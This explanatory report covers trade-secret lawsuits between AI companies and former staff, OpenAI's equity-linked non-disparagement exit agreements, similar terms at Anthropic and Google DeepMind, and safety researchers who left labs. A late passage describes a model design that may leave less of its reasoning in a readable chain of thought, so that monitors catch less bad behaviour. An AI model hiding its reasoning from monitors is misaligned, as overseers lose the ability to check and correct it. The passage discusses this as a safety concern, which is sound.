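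Lin did not formally bar Li from joining OpenAI, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act would not have allowed her to. But generative AI is OpenAI's main business and was Li's whole job, so being free to take another role there helped him little. OpenAI withdrew its offer and he never started. Li had agreed at the hearing that the order could run until 7 October, about five weeks, and Lin had evidence that he had taken files. The condition that xAI itself had to confirm the deletion is harder to defend, because xAI had an interest in keeping him idle. The best argument for it is that Li had allegedly already hidden accounts from the company.

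It is unclear whether Lin extended the order past 7 October. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (June 2026) mentions no judgment or settlement in Li's own case.

### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. Its theory was that OpenAI had coordinated a raid on its staff to get its secrets. Eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, and xAI accused two of them, Li and an engineer named Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code around the time they accepted their offers. It noted that the same OpenAI recruiter had contacted several of the eight over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One of her messages to Li, sent the day before the alleged copying, contained a link that xAI believed led to a cloud storage location.

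In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI (2025) said the link led to a recruiting portal that held documents about pay and benefits and did not let Li upload anything. It said it never asked Li for code, never received any from him, and did not know he had copied any. It also requires new employees to promise not to bring confidential information from earlier jobs. OpenAI pointed out that xAI's founders had come from competitors, including OpenAI and Google.

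OpenAI in turn accused xAI of suing to "bully and threaten" people who exercised their right to leave and to "chill further flight from xAI". OpenAI benefits from this reading, but it offered some specific support. According to OpenAI, its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI before the suit what information was missing, so that they could look for it, and xAI did not answer. xAI did not ask for a restraining order against OpenAI, which is odd for a company that believed a competitor was about to use its source code. It also named several other former employees in its public complaint without accusing them of taking anything.

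One of the eight was a senior finance executive. xAI alleged that he quit as part of a "corrupt bargain" to exploit its data-center plans for OpenAI. OpenAI replied that he left because he refused to tolerate unlawful activity he had seen at xAI, and that he first spoke to OpenAI several weeks later. He had made the same allegation in an arbitration claim against xAI. The suit ended without a ruling on which account was true. If OpenAI's account is right, xAI publicly accused him of corruption after he objected to its conduct.

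Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. She found that xAI had described what Li and Fraiture did before they joined OpenAI, or tried to join it, but no wrongdoing by OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead points to eight people who left at around the same time. Lin did not find Li and Fraiture innocent, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they add up to a plausible legal claim.

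Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, explains the reasoning in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A company can misappropriate a secret itself or induce someone else to do so, but xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the files, put them into its systems, or made anyone's job depend on handing them over. The timing of the downloads and the use of Signal were equally consistent with a plot and with ordinary recruiting of two employees who copied files for their own reasons.

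California rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which xAI could have relied on in some other states. California courts have also held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation.

xAI also argued that OpenAI was responsible for the two men's actions, since employers are often responsible for what their employees do in the course of their work. Schrager reports in *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* that Lin rejected this argument because the men did not work at OpenAI when they allegedly took the files, and xAI offered no evidence that they had used the files there afterwards. Tishler points out that xAI had made it almost impossible to argue that OpenAI had used Li's files, because it had obtained an order that kept him out of OpenAI.

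xAI then asked Lin to pause the case for six months while it looked for more evidence. She refused in March. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), she thought that xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued.

xAI's amended complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The Next Web (2026) reports that xAI accused OpenAI of wanting secrets about Grok 4, a model that xAI had released that July, because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good answers and that Li understood well. This was a better theory than the one about eight departures, because it at least involved something OpenAI had done. But Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June 2026, this time for good. She held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal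 anything confidential, or that its engineers knew that he might have. She described asking a candidate about past projects as a routine part of hiring, and she warned that otherwise any employer could face liability for inquiring about a candidate's earlier work.

The ruling seems to set the right rule for employers, since no one can sensibly hire a researcher without asking what she has worked on. But it protects the company more than the candidate. An interviewer may have no reason to know which details are secret, in which case the company is not liable. The candidate usually does know, or ought to, so she can still break her NDA by revealing too much in her answer.

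xAI may not have appealed. A losing party normally has 30 days to do so, and Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), a page that collects coverage of the case, listed nothing newer than the June dismissal as of 20 July. That is weak evidence, since a news site can miss a filing.

Even if Lin had let the case continue, xAI would have struggled to prove that OpenAI used its code. In older cases, the evidence was often visible from outside the company. Tishler describes a 2019 suit in which the self-driving company WeRide accused former executives of copying its source code for a new competitor, AllRide. WeRide's expert testified that AllRide could not have developed the driving skills it showed in public just ten weeks after one of the executives left WeRide. AllRide had also mounted its radar on the front of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere.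 The court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction.

Similar evidence about a language model is hard to imagine. AI companies release new capabilities all the time, so a sudden improvement is not suspicious, and even the people who train these models often cannot explain what produced a particular skill. A company in xAI's position may therefore have a real grievance against its competitor that it cannot prove. Proving what an engineer downloaded to his own account is far easier, so the company has a practical reason to sue him even if it cares more about the competitor.

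### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple sued on 10 July 2026 over OpenAI's plans to make consumer devices. The defendants were OpenAI; io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI had bought for nearly $6.5 billion; and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan spent 24 years at Apple and led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch before he co-founded io and became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Liu worked at Apple for eight years as an electrical engineer and joined OpenAI in January 2026.

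The AZB's *Apple Lawsuit* (2026) summarizes the 41-page complaint. Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop, found that a flaw let him into Apple's network after he left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. He allegedly messaged a former colleague that he still had access. Apple also alleges that Tan used its internal project names in job interviews, and that OpenAI encouraged candidates to bring batteries, circuit boards and other components to "show and tell" sessions.

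Apple's suit differs from xAI's in its claims about the interviews. After the February dismissal, Tishler wrote that xAI would need something like a recruiter's explicit instruction to bring confidential material. Apple alleges almost exactly that, and says a senior OpenAI executive was involved. Interviewers routinely ask engineers what they worked on, but a request to bring an unreleased circuit board would be hard to explain.

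OpenAI denies the allegations. In August it asked the court to dismiss the case as speculation, calling Apple's complaint "rotten to its core" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Fights To Toss Apple's 'Rotten' Trade Secret Theft Suit*). It also says that Apple is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft. OpenAI and the two employees say that Apple built its case by monitoring Liu's personal messages without authorization after he resigned (ETV Bharat, 2026, *OpenAI Files Counterclaims Against Apple In Hardware Secrets Case*).

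The same month, Apple claimed that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Apple called this "misappropriation at the organizational level". It did not make these employees defendants, though they may become witnesses.

On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some evidence earlier than usual because he was worried that evidence might disappear. TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) lists what he granted, including copies of devices that OpenAI had already examined, the guides its interviewers used with candidates from Apple, and messages between Liu and another former Apple employee. Davila also authorized depositions of both of them and of Tan. But he refused early access to OpenAI's research on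 batteries, power management and metal finishes. He found Apple's phrase "Apple Originated Information" too vague to use in an order and gave Apple five days to propose something narrower. This protected the employees as well as OpenAI, since they could hardly obey an order that didn't define the information it covered.

At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continued, and agreed to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination. Davila can enforce the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, but it is not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong. An Apple spokesperson later said OpenAI had been "ordered" to stop using Apple's information, which makes the hearing sound more conclusive than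 it was.

Hours before that hearing, OpenAI had made a nearly identical accusation against a former employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and then gone back. OpenAI alleged that this person sent more than a hundred highly confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for this. The accusation shows how quickly a company that complains about trade-secret accusations can make one itself. OpenAI's defence of job mobility can still be sincere, since a company can consistently welcome new hires and object when someone takes files.

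OpenAI countersued on 27 November. CNN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight* reports OpenAI's claim that Apple encourages staff to keep work files in personal iCloud and iMessage accounts. OpenAI says that when someone resigns to join a competitor, Apple asks her to leave the same day, so she has no chance to separate Apple's files from her own. It calls these policies "trapdoors" that let Apple accuse almost anyone of theft. Apple responds that it gives staff work iCloud accounts, trains them to keep work files separate, and doesn't pursue people who keep files by accident.

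The court has yet to decide who is right about Apple's practices, but a departing engineer may have ten years of work messages on her own phone and not know whether the company will treat them as kept by accident or as evidence against her. Companies could reduce this risk with little effort by going through an employee's accounts with her before she leaves.

Apple then alleged conduct that accidental retention would not explain. In an amended complaint reported on 1 December, it said it had identified 481 stolen trade secrets. According to Engadget's *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*, Apple says that Tan moved tens of thousands of confidential files and his work email account to a personal computer, and obscured the confidentiality markings on some documents. The files allegedly included mock-ups of possible products, detailed costs, and lists of employees'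 salaries and ratings. In response, OpenAI repeated its claim that Apple sets traps for people who want to leave.

*Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware* (Clough, 2026) reports that Apple found this material through the early discovery that Davila had ordered. xAI lost its suit before it could search OpenAI's records in the same way, so it is hard to compare how well founded the two companies' suspicions were. OpenAI may have had nothing of xAI's, or xAI may have been unable to describe enough to be allowed to search. Lin's approach will sometimes protect a company that has misused a secret. Without it, any employer that lost eight people could search a competitor's files, and would learn some of the competitor's secrets by doing so.

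### What the employees faced and what OpenAI faced

xAI's suits cost OpenAI legal fees and some bad publicity, and OpenAI won. Li lost the job he had accepted, surrendered his devices, and needed a criminal defence lawyer as well as a civil one. Bloomberg Law's headline after the September hearing referred to a criminal probe. In the same court filing in which OpenAI promised to support its employees "every step of the way", it stressed that Li had never become one. OpenAI had little choice about withdrawing his offer once a judge had barred him from the work. But an engineer who expects a new employer to protect her should notice that Li was on his own before he had started.

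The Apple case has been harder on OpenAI than the xAI case, because OpenAI had to restrict its product development and hand over evidence. Tan and Liu also face claims for breach of contract and damages, but OpenAI has defended them. They have fared better than Li so far, perhaps because they already worked for OpenAI when Apple sued and because OpenAI would find it hard to disown Tan, who runs its hardware division.

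Most people who change jobs are in neither position. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple has sued two of them. OpenAI agreed to copy the devices of 14 people, at most 3.5% of that group. Apple's lawyer told Davila that OpenAI did not have "400 bad apples". xAI accused only some of the eight people who left of taking anything. An engineer who takes no files therefore seems unlikely to become a defendant, at least in California.

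But leaving can also harm engineers who aren't sued. A public complaint may name them without accusing them of anything, as happened to some of xAI's former staff, or their old employer's lawyers may question them for a day. They also have to decide whether to leave without knowing how their employer will react. Li could probably afford a long case because he had sold nearly $7 million of stock, but an engineer two years out of university usually can't.

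### Other suits, and whether they involve safety researchers

Lawyers expect more cases like these. Tishler cites the speed at which people move between AI companies and the growing amount at stake, but she does not offer a count. The evidence that trade-secret suits are increasing in AI is therefore mostly a series of prominent examples. In September 2025, Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor, alleging that a former employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents. The following month, the software company Palantir sued former employees who had gone to the AI start-up Percepta, alleging that they had broken their non-compete and confidentiality agreements.

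The industry employs far more people than it did a few years ago, so some increase in lawsuits would not be surprising even if companies were no quicker to sue. Technology companies also sued over departing engineers before the current boom. Apple, for example, sued the chip start-up Rivos in 2022 and settled two years later.

None of the individual defendants in these cases was a safety researcher. Li trained a commercial model, Liu and Tan worked on consumer devices, and Levandowski built self-driving cars. They all joined or founded competitors, and none was sued for warning the public. The suits are therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen to a researcher who left for an independent research organisation. Such an organisation doesn't sell a competing product, so her old employer would lose less from the move and have less reason to sue.

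The xAI cases still have some bearing on safety work. According to Tishler's summary of xAI's October 2025 complaint against OpenAI, xAI listed its "proprietary safety tuning protocols" among its trade secrets. These are presumably its methods for training Grok not to give harmful answers. xAI may be entitled to keep them secret, since they cost money to develop and disclosing them could help people get around them. But a safety researcher at xAI would have worked on these methods, and would need to use what she knew about them to explain why she thought they were inadequate.

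The restraining order against Li would also have been a serious obstacle for someone in her position. As worded, Lin's order barred Li from discussing generative AI with OpenAI's customers until xAI confirmed that he had no more of its files. An independent research organisation that pays to test OpenAI's models is a customer, so Li could not have discussed generative AI with its staff.

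## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

A company can keep former staff quiet without suing them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life, and told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, but most of the people who left seem to have signed.

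### How the arrangement worked

OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, in units of a holding company. They earned the units gradually and assumed that vested units were theirs, like salary they had already been paid. The company was worth about $80 billion in early 2024, so the units earned over a few years could be worth millions of dollars.

The threat began in the holding company's incorporation documents, which the journalist Kelsey Piper obtained for Vox. Under one clause, former employees lost their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far, and companies often ask for one when they pay severance. A new recruit who noticed the clause would probably have thought it required only that promise.

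When she left, she found that the release she had to sign to keep her vested equity also contained a non-disparagement clause. According to excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, she had to promise not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause covered derogatory statements as well as defamatory ones, so even a true statement could break it. She also had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever", and she would be liable for all the damages OpenAI suffered if she broke it. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it.

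The equity documents gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven. One employee asked for another week and was told that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Seven days is close to the legal minimum in California, where employers must give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about such an agreement.

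One man refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI is private, so its staff can't sell their equity on a stock exchange and have to wait for these occasional sales. The incorporation documents let the company decide who could take part. Equity that can't be sold is of little use to its holder, at least until the company goes public, so excluding someone from the sales did much the same damage as cancelling their units. It also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

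### Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox articles

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he had quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose all his vested equity, which he later put at about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* mentions an unnamed former employee who reported giving up equity worth several times their family's net worth.

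Kokotajlo could say what he had turned down because he hadn't signed the agreement, which barred anyone who signed from mentioning it. This secrecy clause hid the arrangement from current staff as well as the public, and many employees learned about it from the press.

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's main long-term safety team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

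The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologized and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have known. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Piper's second article, on 22 May, made these explanations harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, in three places. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president for personnel, had signed a separation letter saying in plain language that the employee must sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement.

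Gizmodo thought the documents suggested Altman did know. He signed them, but chief executives often sign long documents without reading them closely, so his account could be true. Kwon's position is more awkward, because the threat was explicit in the letter with his signature. OpenAI's representatives also repeated the threat to departing staff that spring, so somebody at the company understood what the clause was for.

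### Whom OpenAI released

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former employees from the clauses, but not those whose clause was mutual.

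Under a mutual clause the company also promises not to criticise the employee. There is a reasonable argument for leaving these clauses in place, since OpenAI can't fairly cancel its own promise without asking the employee, but it could have offered each person the choice of ending the clause. People who negotiate mutual terms also tend to be senior, and they often know more that the public would want to hear.

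Some of the emails stated that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which described its present plans but did not release anyone. Others released people from the promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff, but not from the promise of secrecy. One former employee who got such an email wanted to announce it, but realised he still wasn't allowed to mention that the agreement existed. He asked the personnel department for permission and got it, but others may have said nothing.

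OpenAI said little about the share sales. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. Piper pointed out that the company had not yet promised to include people who refused to sign or who criticised it.

Outsiders tried to work out who was still bound. The LessWrong post listed more than 500 former staff who might have signed and invited anyone who was free to speak to say so. When it appeared, only five of them had publicly reported being released. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for data. The company removes the notice if it receives one, so readers can infer that a demand has arrived. Each former employee who announced that she was free would make the others' silence stronger evidence that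 they were still bound.

The list was a clever idea, but it could only show who might be bound. Several people on it replied that they had never signed, and their names were removed. The list also included people who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI, some in senior posts at the US and British governments' AI safety institutes. That was a fair worry, since someone who isn't allowed to criticise OpenAI is badly placed to assess it. Most people who received a release probably didn't announce it, so the five announcements are weak evidence of how many OpenAI had released.

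The writers may also have overstated what the agreement prohibited. They read a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as a ban on anything that might harm the company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the clause was only meant to stop people from taking those relationships for themselves, and the writers conceded he might be right.

### Would a court have enforced the agreement?

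OpenAI's critics thought the exit agreement was probably unenforceable. Beth Barnes signed the release when she left OpenAI and now leads research at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that, according to recent legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

A contributor to *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, had not seen the contracts but argued from general contract law. A person who accepts new terms normally has to get something new in return, and OpenAI was offering employees only what they had already earned. Contract law also disfavors unexpected terms, the contributor argued. Employees had agreed to sign a "general release" when they left, but nobody would expect that to include a lifelong ban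 on criticism.

OpenAI could have argued that the units had always come with this condition, so employees didn't fully own them until they signed. That argument is reasonable for the release of legal claims, because the equity documents mentioned a release, but much weaker for the non-disparagement clause. California also forbids employers from demanding a release before they pay wages that are due, although a court might not have treated the units as wages.

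But OpenAI could carry out its threat without going to court. It only had to change its own records to cancel a critic's units or leave her out of a share sale, and she would then have had to sue to get her money. To collect damages from her instead, OpenAI would have had to sue her, prove what her criticism had cost it, and put up with the publicity. Barnes thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be totally against OpenAI's interests.

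Suppose a former employee had $2 million in vested units, and a good lawyer told her she was 90% likely to win. If she criticised OpenAI, she would still have a 10% chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of $200,000 before legal fees. Few people would risk that much to criticise a former employer. She also had only a week to find the lawyer, and she couldn't ask colleagues who had already left what they had done, because they had promised not to tell. This helps explain why the threat worked even though OpenAI never carried it out. Researchers have studied the same effect with unenforceable non-compete clauses.

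It is harder to say how much criticism the clause prevented. Vox reported that most former employees gave in and signed, but some may have had nothing critical to say. Barnes could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She had sold her equity the year before, and she was pretty sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take it back. She had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. To the extent that the clause influenced her at all, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

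Barnes did think that many researchers, herself included, felt unable to criticise AI companies openly, but she attributed this mainly to causes other than non-disparagement clauses. Ordinary NDAs already forbid criticism based on what someone saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause only adds a ban on criticism based on public information. Companies can also retaliate informally, for instance by losing interest in joint research or making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

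Barnes is one person, and someone who has sold her shares has less to fear than someone who still holds them. But she is surely right about NDAs. The people OpenAI released from the non-disparagement clause could call the company reckless, but the NDA still stopped many of them from giving their reasons.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In the summer of 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, about the agreements. On 1 July their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to ask for an investigation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

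The lawyers relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the company silenced anyone, because it can treat the wording of a contract as a violation.

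The letter alleged that OpenAI had broken the rule in several ways. It said the company's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also said OpenAI made employees keep the agreements secret and give up the rewards that Congress had created for successful whistleblowers. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* names the firm behind the letter as Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which represents whistleblowers, so its account is one side's case.

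OpenAI had by then changed its exit papers, but the lawyers argued that this shouldn't protect it from SEC sanctions. In 2015 the SEC had sanctioned the engineering contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR agreed to correct the wording and contact the people who had signed it. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements with clients. Being a private company didn't exempt OpenAI either, since in 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over its separation agreements.

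OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, also wrote to the company about its NDAs. No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements has become public, but the SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential and may close one without announcing it.

Even a fine would have helped safety researchers only a little. Rule 21F-17 protects someone who tells the SEC that a company may have misled its investors. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous might be able to report it on those grounds if the company has told investors the model is safe. But neither the rule nor the immunity in federal trade-secret law protects her if she talks to a journalist or publishes what she knows.

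### Anthropic's severance agreements

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had also asked departing staff for non-disparagement promises. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised the matter on the site in mid-2024. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months there, confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a concealed non-disparagement agreement. He received a cash payment for signing and had no equity for the company to threaten. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered turning down the money.

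Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the promise against people who raised safety concerns. When Habryka pressed him, McCandlish clarified in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements, and said it would still honour mutual ones. Anthropic released Nanda completely when he asked.

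Nanda's bargain was much fairer than the one OpenAI offered, because he got new money for a new promise and would have kept everything he had already earned if he had refused. The secrecy is harder to defend. A company might reasonably keep severance terms confidential because the next person to leave might demand the same amount. That justifies hiding the sum, but not the fact that the company has paid someone not to criticise it. People outside Anthropic could easily have mistaken Nanda's silence for approval.

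### Exit terms in 2026

Companies rarely publish their exit terms, so outsiders mostly hear about them when somebody leaves and complains. This happened at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's military work and told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it had no exception for protected disclosures, which are reports that people can legally make without facing retaliation.

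IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that current staff in Britain then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told them the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later Google said new contracts would no longer restrict criticism after employment ends, but it left existing contracts unchanged.

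British law already voids such a clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. But a former employee who objects to a military contract may not be reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety, so she can't be sure the law covers her. Google says it won't enforce the clause, but a later executive could decide otherwise, as with some of OpenAI's emails. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that staff want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too. Google would lose very little by doing so if it doesn't intend to enforce the clause.

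OpenAI's staff now criticise the company in public while they still work there. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, who wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, but they called this a pretext and said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

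According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, and OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI hasn't publicly described the information or what the three fired employees did with it, so outsiders can't tell who is right. If the three passed on confidential material without permission, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to dismiss them.

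All three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership within days of losing their jobs, which few people would have risked under the old exit agreement. They asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

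## Safety researchers who leave for independent research organisations

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) for a non-profit must normally still keep the developer's secrets. She can say more in some ways, because the company no longer reviews her drafts. Several researchers have described their own moves, and their restrictions varied a good deal.

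### What six people could say after leaving

Jacob Hilton left OpenAI in 2023 for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. He later wrote on X that he had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement clause only to avoid losing his vested equity. OpenAI released him from the clause in May 2024. His new employer's research is largely mathematical and doesn't depend on OpenAI's secrets, so the clause probably restricted what he could say about OpenAI more than it restricted his work.

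The non-disparagement agreement was a bigger problem for Beth Barnes, because she heads METR, which tests OpenAI's models. Until OpenAI released her, she was bound by a promise not to disparage the company, and if her agreement had the usual secrecy clause, she couldn't tell anyone about that promise. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* records that OpenAI had released her by mid-2024, and that METR's head of policy, Chris Painter, had never signed such an agreement.

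Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024 partly because of limits on what he could publish as an employee. He wrote on his blog that some review was reasonable in industry, and that he had helped write OpenAI's rules, but that the constraints had become too much for him. Leaving eased those constraints, though he presumably still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), which lists Brundage as an independent co-author, describes how outsiders could check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies.

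The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025. Wired reported that in his parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous research and advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company should build solutions as well as point out problems. The dispute wasn't about trade secrets, since a finding that AI will eliminate jobs may embarrass a company that sells AI but is of little use to a competitor.

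Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes months of trying to stop Google from selling its AI to the US military without binding restrictions. He names the executives he approached, reprints a message he posted on an internal channel, and reports that senior managers insisted Google would not sign. An NDA that defines confidential information broadly could well cover some of this, but hardly any of it would help a competitor build a model.

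Turner also left out the petition that about 250 colleagues signed, because he had told them it was not public, although the New York Times had already reported parts of it. He wouldn't describe his lunch with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he quoted nobody's private words without permission, which meant omitting material that would have supported his case. He says he held these things back out of courtesy and because of promises to colleagues, not because of a contract with Google. He did publish a generic version of his 25-page proposal for contract terms. He had written the proposal in his own time and on vacation days, which was prudent because employers often own what their staff write at work.

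Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code, so he knew some of what AI companies guard most closely. In September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought neither company was acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). He could say that without revealing a secret. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He also points out that serious people in the industry have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. A claim that a particular training run had gone wrong would have been more useful to a regulator, but much riskier for him.

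### When the safety finding is also the secret

Researchers at OpenAI faced a harder problem in 2026, because the design that worried them was one of the company's most valuable secrets. Current AI agents reason in a chain of thought, a written scratchpad that people can read to check what a model is trying to do. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI changed its architecture so that a model can think for longer before it writes each piece of the scratchpad. This seems to make the model more capable, but it may leave less of its reasoning in the scratchpad for people to check.

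A competitor would like to know how OpenAI did this, so the design could easily qualify as a trade secret. But a researcher who thinks the design is dangerous can't fully explain why without describing it. She could publish only a result, for instance that monitors caught 90% of bad behaviour in the old model and 60% in the new one (invented figures). That would warn people, but a skilled reader might guess something about the design from the drop. OpenAI could then argue that she had disclosed a secret, and her NDA would probably cover the figures anyway.

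Researchers can argue against a kind of design without revealing any company's version of it. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason less visibly. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn, helped write a similar proposal inside the company. Balesni says in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.

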